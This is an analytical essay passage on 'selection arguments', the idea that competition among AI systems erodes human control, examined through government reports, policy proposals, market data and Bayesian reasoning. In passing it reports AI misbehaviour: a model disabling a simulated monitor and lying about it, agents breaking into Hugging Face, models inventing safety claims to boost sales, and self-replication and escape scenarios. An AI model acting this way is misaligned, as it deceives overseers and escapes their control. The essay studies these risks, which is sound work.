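MIRI also regained standing mainly with the public. Five months after the book, the leaders polled for the Summit on Existential Security still didn't, on average, want more work on takeover by misaligned AI. The book may have introduced politicians to MIRI's argument, but it contained little that was new to researchers who had rejected that argument in 2022. Selection arguments grew mostly in journals and at conferences, where MIRI hadn't regained much standing, so its return is a weaker test than it first appears of whether its earlier decline made room for them.

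The alarming events of 2026 didn't clearly favour either view. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of AIs that cooperate than to a struggle in which the fittest agents spread. But these agents came from one company and were in one evaluation, so their cooperation is less surprising than cooperation between superintelligences with different goals would be. The break-in also showed that a large population of AI agents can cause serious trouble well before any of them can take over the world, which Christiano had expected but *AGI Ruin* gave readers little reason to expect.

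## Did governments favour these arguments?

When governments turned to AI safety in 2023, they worried mostly about misuse, cyberattacks and models that people couldn't control. The main reports written for them contain only a few sentences on selection arguments. A more modest claim from economics, that competition tempts companies to spend too little on safety, got more attention. Official interest probably brought more readers to all arguments about AI risk, but it did little to make selection arguments more prominent relative to the others.

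There was some reason to expect governments to favour selection arguments. Officials regularly deal with arms races and failing institutions, but few have had to think about the inner goals of a superintelligence. Writers who wanted to influence policy might therefore have chosen to talk about competition. If many did, selection arguments should feature heavily in the texts that governments asked for, and writers should use them more when addressing officials than when addressing researchers.

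### The policy turn

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration listed misuse, problems of control and cyberattacks among the particular safety risks at the frontier of AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes the same year.

Hendrycks had posted his paper seven months before the summit, so the summit can't have prompted it. But funders were already paying for work on policy. A researcher who compiled 323 events in AI safety counted $0.4 million in grants for AI governance in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023. The grants had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, nearly three times the previous year's total, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Starting from 2018 exaggerates the growth, since in 2019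 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to found a single policy centre at Georgetown University.

Governments then became participants. Government bodies accounted for none of the recorded events in the early years and 24% in 2024–2026. They also became large funders, with $159 million from the British institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. The researcher covered recent years more fully, which may explain part of the increase, but some of it must be real because the institutes didn't exist before 2023.

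For this to explain why selection arguments gained on their rivals, officials would have to have preferred them.

### Competition as a reason to hurry

Officials disagreed about what safety meant. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared two American policy texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was about unintended harms such as discrimination, while California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, challenged the focus on extinction at the time of the Bletchley summit. She asked "is that not existential for her?" about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

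None of these positions depends on a selection argument. Wang thought that people with different ideas of safety found common ground in national security, especially in rivalry with China. American limits on chip exports were mostly about competition, but they could also pass for safety policy because they restricted who could build the most capable systems. Talk of existential risk made the prospect of China winning more frightening.

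So officials seem to understand competition readily, which fits the hypothesis, but they have often taken it as a reason to get ahead. Selection arguments imply that the race itself is dangerous, and that a country could win it and still end up with systems it doesn't control. An official who already thinks of AI as a race may find this harder to accept than someone who has never thought about AI.

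### What the international reports covered

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific report on the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired both full editions. The first, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), involved 96 experts. The contents lists of the two editions show roughly how many pages each subject got:

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
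|---|---|---|
| All malicious use | 26 | 26 |
| – of which cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| – of which biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour markets | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 |
| Selection or gradual disempowerment | no section | no section |

The second edition dropped subjects such as privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, and its chapter on risks shrank from about 96 pages to 52. Malicious use still took up 26 pages, so its share of the chapter rose from about a quarter to a half.

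Both editions have a category called "systemic risks". In 2025 it included market concentration, where the worry is that hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same few models, so one fault could affect them all at once. This is almost the opposite of what selection arguments are about, because selection needs systems that differ from one another.

Bengio and colleagues did discuss competition in 2026, in two paragraphs of a later chapter. In the first, they say that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term. They make a similar point about countries in the second, and in a few other passages they mention pressure to deploy AI quickly or cut spending on safeguards.

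This covers an important part of the selection argument, that careful developers fall behind. But the two paragraphs are under the heading of market failures, alongside unclear legal liability. A market failure occurs when companies' incentives lead to a bad result for society, such as pollution that a factory doesn't pay for. The usual answer is to make companies pay for the harm or to set a minimum standard. Bengio and colleagues don't say that competition could change which kinds of AI system exist, or that it could leave people with less influence even if every company met the standard.

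Bengio and colleagues mention the two best-known selection papers only in passing. Hendrycks's paper is one of six sources for a sentence saying that loss-of-control scenarios differ in severity, extent and speed. They cite *Gradual Disempowerment* for a single sentence, which says that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI and so make institutions less accountable. Kulveit and colleagues had claimed much more in that paper, where they expected economies and states to stop serving people they no longer needed. Bengio and colleagues call possibilities of this kind "highly speculative". A footnote says that their section on loss of control is about the "active" kind and sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions.

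The writers must have known about the arguments. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, were in the writing group, as was Kasirzadeh, and Hendrycks was an informal reviewer. A better explanation is that the report summarises published evidence, and there was very little about slow changes across a whole society. Relying on published evidence is sensible for a scientific report, but it favours dangers that researchers can test in a laboratory.

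The page counts are also an imperfect guide to what governments wanted. Governments nominated members of the panel that advised the writers, but the writers were independent and had full discretion over the content. The counts most directly reflect what experts thought officials should know.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar impression. It has a section on assessing the risk of losing control, in a chapter that also covers testing systems and predicting their effects. Loss of control had become an official subject by then, but researchers can study it without assuming that competition among many systems would cause it.

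### "Systemic risk" in European law

The term "systemic risk" can mislead anyone who searches official texts for selection arguments. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

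Under the Act, a single model can pose a systemic risk even if it has no competitors. Selection arguments, by contrast, could apply to thousands of modest models that all fall below the threshold. None would be dangerous alone, but companies that used them to replace people's judgement might keep displacing companies that didn't.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. None of the four is about competition between developers or about institutions that stop needing people.

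The rules might still reduce the competitive pressure that Critch described. If every developer of a highly capable model has to assess the same dangers, a company loses less by being careful. A law can therefore do some of what proponents of selection arguments recommend, even if nobody who drafted it had those arguments in mind.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and later that year its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither name suggests government support for selection arguments, since "security" brings to mind hackers and weapons, and "innovation" suggests that the government wants more AI. But a new name is weak evidence about what an institute's staff do.

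The British institute continued to study control after the change. In 2025 it published tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, which feral evolution would require. It found that they couldn't yet do this reliably, partly because customers must pass an identity check to rent cloud computing.

However, the tests measured one model at a time, and an institute can run them on a model before a company releases it. Finding out whether deceptive systems win more customers than honest ones would take sales records from several competing companies, which have little reason to share them. An official who wanted results before the next summit would have had good reason to choose the tests.

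### Hendrycks writes for governments

Hendrycks is the best test case for the hypothesis because he has written for both researchers and officials. In May 2023, two months after his paper on natural selection, his Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement for a wide audience. It compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and didn't mention competition.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) addressed governments at much greater length. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper's main idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking its data centres, and this threat should deter states from trying. The paper also proposed keeping dangerous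 AI away from terrorists and making countries more competitive, for example by manufacturing chips at home.

The selection argument remains mainly in a section on the "erosion of control", which takes up less than one of the main text's roughly 30 pages. According to this section, people who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind those who let it. Companies then replace human managers, and armies automate because an army without AI would lose. Eventually nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. People lose control through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money.

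This is close to Critch's story about automated firms. The section cites Hendrycks's 2023 paper once, but leaves out its examples of lions and cuckoos, the conditions for natural selection and the prediction that AI systems will become selfish. It therefore keeps the argument about firms and states but little of the argument about which AI systems get copied.

Some of the selection argument reappears in the remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They oppose giving AI systems property or voting rights partly because anyone can copy an AI in seconds, while a child takes decades to grow up, so AI systems with rights could soon outnumber people. They also want every AI agent to have an identifier that links it to a legally responsible person or company, and want agents to refuse to trade with those that lack one. An agent with no one responsible for it would then find it harder to pay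 for computing power. Another proposal, a public record of how agents have behaved, could help customers choose honest ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a weaker answer to the erosion of control itself. It recommends better forecasts and giving AIs fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and openness that a lawyer owes a client. Such an AI would keep its owner informed, but an informed owner can still lose to a competitor who doesn't stop to check. The paper also treats this response as part of making countries more competitive, and to that end it recommends adopting AI quickly, if prudently, in the economy and the armed forces. Faster adoption would increase the pressure that the paper blames for the erosion of control.

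Its discussion of unemployment includes a more direct proposal, under which each citizen could hold a key to a share of the country's computing power and use, lease or withhold that share. The keys would give people some of the leverage that workers now have through strikes. This is one of the few concrete answers to gradual disempowerment in texts written for governments, though a government that no longer needed its citizens might cancel their keys.

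Competition plays a large part in the rest of the argument, but mostly as a reason for states to gamble on letting AI systems do AI research without people. In one illustration, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A state that feared defeat might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control. By comparison, when scientists wondered whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the limit of acceptable risk at three in a million.

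The catastrophe at the end of this race is a single-takeover scenario, or close to it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "there may be no wrestling back control" after the release of just one powerful system. In 2023, Hendrycks had contrasted his view with the idea that only the AI in one laboratory's server room mattered. Writing for governments two years later, he gave more space to weapons, terrorism and runaway superintelligence than to selection. He may have changed his mind, or his co-authors may have had different priorities, but the hypothesis predicts the opposite shift.

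### Reasons to avoid the subject

In "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches", an essay that followed the 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit argued that the lack of interest could be explained by institutions having reasons to avoid the subject. He also compared a habit in how people discuss it to a shell game, in which a trickster keeps moving a hidden ball. Someone might say that the state will look after people when the economy no longer needs them. When asked why the state would do so, the same person points to something else, such as voters or culture, without ever resolving the difficulty.

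This might apply to a ministry. If the danger comes from terrorists or a rogue model, officials have to stop someone or something other than themselves. Gradual disempowerment suggests that their own government could become a threat to its citizens by buying AI to cut costs, which ministers tend to present as an achievement. No single agency is responsible for preventing this.

The official texts fit Kulveit's explanation, but they would look much the same if officials and their advisers had considered the argument and found too little evidence for it. Avoidance would be more likely if official reports gave plenty of space to other speculative dangers that had equally little evidence but were less awkward for governments. Loss of control through a rogue model comes close to being such a danger. Bengio and colleagues gave it eight pages in 2026, although they wrote that current systems lacked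 the abilities to cause it. But researchers had at least seen early signs in experiments, such as a model that disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about having done so, so the comparison supports Kulveit only slightly.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some politicians have taken up superintelligence, although the hypothesis also assumes that the idea is too strange for them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence"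 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

The bill's target is much closer to MIRI's view, which the institute had been publicly campaigning for, than to selection arguments. The bill shows that politicians can turn the idea of superintelligence into a bill, which weakens the main reason for expecting them to favour selection arguments. But it has not become law, and two members of Congress can introduce a bill that most of their colleagues oppose, so it doesn't show that legislators in general prefer this view of the danger.

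Superintelligence may be the easier idea to legislate about, because a law can define a kind of system and forbid it. Someone worried about competition could also support the bill, since a ban would bind every American developer at once and no company would lose customers by obeying it. Hendrycks and colleagues had rejected a voluntary halt on similar grounds, arguing that armies want the abilities that would trigger it and that no country could be sure its rivals had stopped. A ban on superintelligence would still let companies and governments replace people with less capable AI, so the process that Kulveit and colleagues described could continue.

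## Which observations should have changed credence, and by how much?

Few observations since 2022 should have changed anyone's credence in selection arguments by much. Most of what happened was easy to predict or supported parts of the argument that people in the field already accepted. The most informative evidence would show whether AI systems that weaken human control gain or lose customers as a result, but nobody has observed either yet.

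### Four premises

The argument needs four premises, and any of them could turn out to be false.

| Premise | What would favour it | What would count against it | What people have seen so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing systems persist | Several developers share the market for years | One developer's lead grows until its rivals give up | Several developers share the market |
| Traits carry over between generations | An unwanted trait survives serious efforts to remove it | Developers reliably remove unwanted traits from the next model | Some of each: one odd habit grew over several models, but OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days |
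| Traits that reduce human control spread better | Cautious developers lose customers because of their caution, or AI systems spread by copying themselves without a human decision | Cautious developers keep their customers, or buyers pay more for systems that ask first | No clear case of either, and self-copying only in tests |
| Developers, buyers and states don't correct this | Companies drop safeguards when they fall behind | Companies keep up costly restraint while rivals carry on | Restraint that has lasted weeks, not years |

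Because the argument needs all four premises, evidence for a premise that someone already believes can't raise her credence in the argument much. Suppose she gives the argument a 10% chance and is already 90% sure that many competing systems will persist. Becoming certain of that would raise her credence in the argument only to 10/90, or about 11%. If she gives the third premise, about which traits spread, a 30% chance, becoming certain of it would raise her credence from 10% to 33%. Evidence about which traits spread could therefore change her credence far more than evidence that many competing systems will persist.

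### The evidence for each premise

The market is crowded. Ramp handles corporate cards and expenses, so it can see which AI developers its American customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI at all, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with two suppliers can easily move work from one to the other, which makes selection between them faster. But these figures are weak evidence about the market in 2036, since one developer could still pull ahead.

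The evidence on inheritance is more mixed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Models in the same family resembled each other more than randomly chosen models did, but two models adapted from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its offspring. Different developers were apparently making similar changes, so a trait can become common because people keep adding it, even if models with it aren't copied more often.

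Laufer and colleagues compared the models' published descriptions, such as their licences, languages and documentation, so their results don't show whether honesty or obedience carries over. Documentation got shorter, and licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the original developer's terms. The drift in licences resembles a loss of control, but a permissive licence doesn't make a model harder to switch off.

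OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and more common still with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. The reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures. This personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word also became more common in answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused models' answers as training data.

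OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase isn't good evidence that developers struggle to remove traits. The case does show that a trait nobody wanted can grow over several models before its developer understands it. It provides no evidence about selection by customers, because they presumably weren't buying ChatGPT for this trait.

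Anthropic is the obvious company to watch for the third premise. In March 2026 the US government labelled it a "supply-chain risk" because it had refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？*, a Chinese news report by 董, says Ramp's economist told TechCrunch that March was Anthropic's best month ever for business adoption. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI on Ramp's measure for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3%.

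This is only weak evidence against the claim that cautious developers lose customers, because businesses may have come for Anthropic's coding tool and not cared about the dispute. The economist's explanation was that a model becomes more appealing when a government calls it too dangerous to use. If so, customers were attracted by how powerful the model seemed, and a reckless company could benefit in the same way.

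Some weak evidence points the other way. In a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, Сизов (2026) writes that by August 2026 Ramp's economist thought Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, had disappointed because of its price and regulators' data-retention rules. Anthropic had to keep users' data for 30 days, which some users resented. The rules were meant to limit risk and may have driven customers away, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the price.

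Market share also depends on what is counted. Ramp's figures include any customer that pays a developer any amount, and they lean towards technology companies. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported that of 162 companies that had named their main platform for AI agents in August, 33% named OpenAI and 11% named Anthropic. A test of whether caution loses a developer customers needs a measure chosen beforehand, because the available measures can support either answer. All these figures predate Anthropic's pause of 30 November, so they can't show whether the pause lost it customers.

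Buyers have little reason to correct harms that fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. In Lo and Zhao's model, finding out which AI systems really help people takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Even if those who check get an extra benefit, checking persists in the model only when enough people already do it.

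We also can't rely on models to resist a company that cares only about sales. In *The Missing Red Line* (2026), models under commercial pressure invented safety claims in 124 cases, such as that a product was "clinically tested", and steered people away from medical professionals in 37. Models differed a lot in how often they did this. But the dishonesty came from pressure that the researchers applied, so we can't infer from these results whether companies that demand it would outsell those that don't.

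*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game about developing AI. Falling behind made players less safe, and they were also more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. We would expect this from the fourth premise, but players in a game don't face regulators, lawsuits or worried employees. Governments can act quickly. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its public release.

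### An illustrative calculation

The illustrative numbers below, for three of these observations, show how much the answer depends on judgement. Nobody has measured the numbers, and other probabilities could give the same ratios.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the argument is right | Probability if it is wrong | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 10% |
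| Companies visibly race | 1.5 | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Experiments link competitive success to dishonesty | 2 | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Developers hold back models | 0.7 | 35% | 50% | 19% |

In odds, the calculation is

1/9 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.7 = 2.1/9

which is a probability of about 19%.

The ratio for racing is probably too high. It assumes a 40% chance of no visible race if the argument were wrong, and few people who had watched the smartphone industry would have put that chance so high. Someone who put the chance of a race at 98% if the argument was right and 95% if it was wrong would have a ratio of 1.03, and her credence would stay at about 10%.

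This is why expected observations barely change credence. Someone who was nearly sure of seeing a race either way had already accounted for it in her 10% credence. She would have learned much more from not seeing one. Even with the more generous figures of 90% and 60%, the absence of a visible race would have had a likelihood ratio of 10/40, or 0.25, and would have cut her credence from 10% to about 3%.

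The ratio of 2 for the experiments depends on how likely she was to read about such results if the argument were wrong. Training a model to please an audience might make it slightly less honest even if dishonest systems never outsell honest ones. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an experiment that finds no effect. The ratio should therefore compare the probabilities of her reading about such a result, which are closer together than the probabilities of the effect itself.

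The ratio of 0.7 for restraint is close to 1 because developers have lost little by it so far. Even in a competitive industry, a company can delay a model for six weeks. Suppose instead that a leading developer held back for a year despite losing a third of its customers. If the probability of that were 5% if the argument is right and 25% if it is wrong, the ratio would be 0.2, and her credence would fall from 25% to about 6% instead of 19%.

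Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each observation adds something the others didn't. Suppose the race had already convinced her that companies will do whatever pleases customers, and she then reads that models trained to please an audience become less honest. Part of that is the same lesson again. If the two observations together deserve a ratio of 2, the experiments add only 2/1.5, or about 1.33, to what she learned from the race. The calculation becomes

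1/9 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.4/9

and she ends up at about 13%.

Reasonable people could differ by more than that. With ratios of 1.1, 1.3 and 0.5, she would end up at 7%, below where she started. With 2, 3 and 0.9, she would reach 38%. So two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether those facts support the argument.

The dates are less open to dispute. In spring 2023, when selection arguments began to gain ground, the race was the only one of the three observations that anyone had made. It justified a rise in credence from 10% to 14%, using the generous ratio of 1.5. A larger rise at that time would have needed another justification.

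### Can a clearer argument justify more confidence?

The argument itself might justify a change in credence. Hendrycks stated it more fully than earlier writers had, and relied mostly on facts his readers already knew. Whether that should raise anyone's credence is a version of the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour posed in 1980.

His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly over time, and Newton's theory couldn't fully account for the shift. Astronomers had known this for over fifty years when Einstein found, in 1915, that his new theory of gravity explained it. He became more confident in the theory, and nearly everyone thinks he was right to. But the usual rule for changing credence seems to forbid it. For a theory *T* and evidence *E*, the rule is

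new credence in *T* = old credence in *T* × P(*E* if *T* is true) / P(*E*)

Einstein was already certain of the shift, so both probabilities on the right were 1 and his credence shouldn't have moved.

The standard reply, from three 1983 papers, is that Einstein did learn something new when he found that his theory implied the shift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out several worries about this reply. For example, the ordinary rules of probability seem to require a person to know all the logical consequences of her beliefs already, so she could never discover one.

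Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, found it bizarre that a purely logical fact could confirm a theory about gravity. He thought the confirming evidence was the shift in Mercury's orbit. In his view, we should ask how probable that shift would be under each theory if we didn't already know it had happened. It was certain under Einstein's theory and extremely unlikely under its only rival, so the likelihood ratio was huge. Einstein learned the ratio from his calculation.

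Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) combined the two ideas. It holds that discovering the link between theory and evidence raises credence, and that we must work out by how much from the probabilities we would give if we didn't know the evidence. Kinney's *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017) objected that such solutions are unsound or poorly motivated when a theory makes the evidence likely without strictly implying it. Selection arguments are in this position because they imply very little for certain.

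Still, most of these philosophers want to explain why Einstein was right, and a reader of Hendrycks could be in a similar position. She may have known for years that developers replaced chess programs they could inspect with neural networks they couldn't. If she had never thought of this as competition working against human oversight, seeing the connection could reasonably raise her credence.

But a reader should raise her credence only once for understanding this connection. Someone who had learned it from Christiano in 2019 or Critch in 2021 had no reason to become more confident when Hendrycks explained it again. How much credence should have risen therefore depends on whether the reader already knew the argument. If many readers in 2023 were new to it, average credence could reasonably have risen without any new fact about AI.

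Sprenger adds that a theory built to fit a known fact isn't confirmed by fitting it. Einstein hadn't used Mercury's orbit to construct his theory, so the orbit could confirm it. Hendrycks and his colleagues, however, looked for industrial disasters that would illustrate their point about competition, and were bound to find some. A careful reader would also look for known facts that would be less likely if the argument were right, such as the falling death rate in commercial aviation, and let those lower her credence.

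Some readers in 2023 had never considered the selection argument, so they had no credence in it to raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal for such cases, in which a person makes room for the new possibility but keeps the ratios between her credences in the old ones. Suppose a reader had considered only two possibilities, a single takeover and no catastrophe, and gave them 20% and 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. She then hears of catastrophe through selection and finds it about as plausible as a takeover. Her odds become 1 to 4 to 1, so her credence in a takeover falls to 17% and she gives selection 17% as well.

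She has learned no new fact about the world and made no mistake. But the proposal doesn't determine how plausible she should find the new possibility. She might well rely on the reputation of whoever told her about it, so social influence can affect her credence even when she follows the rule perfectly.

### Colleagues who read the same papers

She might also consider what her colleagues think. Suppose ten of them find the argument convincing, and each opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they reached their opinions independently, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which would raise her credence from 10% to 87%. If all ten are repeating what they read in one paper, the combined ratio is still about 1.5, and her credence should rise only to 14%.

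Most agreement among colleagues is a mix of independent judgment and deference. Ten people who read the same paper closely might have found ten different mistakes, so it is some evidence for the argument if none of them found any. It is weaker evidence if they read the paper because someone they admire recommended it, or if objecting would have been awkward. A reader can learn a good deal by asking each colleague what they believed before reading the paper and which step they tried hardest to refute.

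Lo and Zhao are only partly independent of Hendrycks, Kulveit and colleagues, and Müller and colleagues, all of whom they cite. But they built their model on work that Lo published with Thomas Brennan in 2011 and 2012, long before the revival. They also found that, under some conditions, selection can favour AI that helps people, a result they couldn't simply have copied from Hendrycks.

They also point to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control and that people should act early to shape it. The essay came three decades before Hendrycks's paper, so it is better evidence of independent agreement than another endorsement from 2024 would be. But Farmer and Belin also drew an analogy with biological evolution. If that analogy is misleading for software, it would have misled all of them in the same way.

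Sceptics share sources too. A reader of one of Boudry's essays on tame and feral AI joked that it was "surely a mere coincidence" that he agreed with all of it. People who follow a writer tend to agree with him already, so their approving comments are weak evidence that he is right.

### Have computer viruses already tested feral evolution?

In the comments under that essay, Boudry extended his comparison of feral AI with computer viruses, calling viruses a natural experiment. Viruses and worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s, across what are now billions of machines, and they haven't taken over the internet or caused civilisation to collapse.

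This is a fair use of evidence, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. If viruses had had a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of 40 years without one would still have been about 5%. With a 1% chance each year, it would have been 67%. So the record is strong evidence against a high yearly risk but only weak evidence against a low one, and even a 1% yearly risk is alarming when the catastrophe is permanent. Everyone who thought about feral AI in 2023 also already knew about viruses, so they should lower their credence now only if they had never made the connection.

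Computer viruses have hardly evolved, either. Boudry described them as constantly mutating, but he and Friederich had classed most of them as a marginal case of natural selection. Some rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but they use a method their programmers built in, and truly new abilities have generally come from the programmers too. The 40-year record of viruses is therefore mostly evidence about how human criminals fare against human defenders, and much weaker evidence about what software would become if it improved over many generations by itself.

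Reproducing is in one respect harder for an AI than for a virus. Another of Boudry's readers pointed out that every processor has an owner who wants to use it, and that training an advanced model takes an enormous amount of computing power. A feral AI that trained its own successors would have to steal so much computing power that people would surely notice. This objection is strong against that kind of feral AI but weaker against a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which never retrains its language model.

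The usual reply to the comparison is that viruses don't reason. A worm tries the weaknesses its author knew about and stops spreading once people fix them. An AI agent can look for new ones, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Such an agent might also notice that defenders are looking for it and change its behaviour. So the quiet record of viruses is a poor guide to how capable AI agents would fare.

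But this reply supports the fear of capable AI in general more than it supports selection arguments. A single system that can reason well enough to escape and survive doesn't need generations of ancestors. A reader who challenged Boudry made this kind of argument, though not in answer to the point about viruses. He thought the danger lay in a superintelligence that prefers some states of the world to others and acts rationally to bring them about. Boudry answered that intelligence doesn't produce such preferences by itself, and that someone has to program them or they have to evolve through selection.

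The reader replied that selection would produce goals, because wanting something is a very good way to score well on a hard task. A machine that really wanted to make the economy grow would beat one that followed a few rules of thumb. If he is right, ordinary training could produce both the reasoning that sets AI apart from viruses and the goals that make it dangerous, before any system escapes human control. Selection among systems would then mainly affect which of them spread.

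The effects of breeding might also outlast human control. Feral dogs descend from tame ones, and as one of Boudry's readers noted, they are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI that escaped after years of selection for docility might stay fairly docile too. But Laufer and colleagues found that models on Hugging Face change far faster from one generation to the next than dogs do. Researchers could test the idea on the same model families by checking whether the original model's refusals and habit of asking permission survive in its descendants, and for how many generations.
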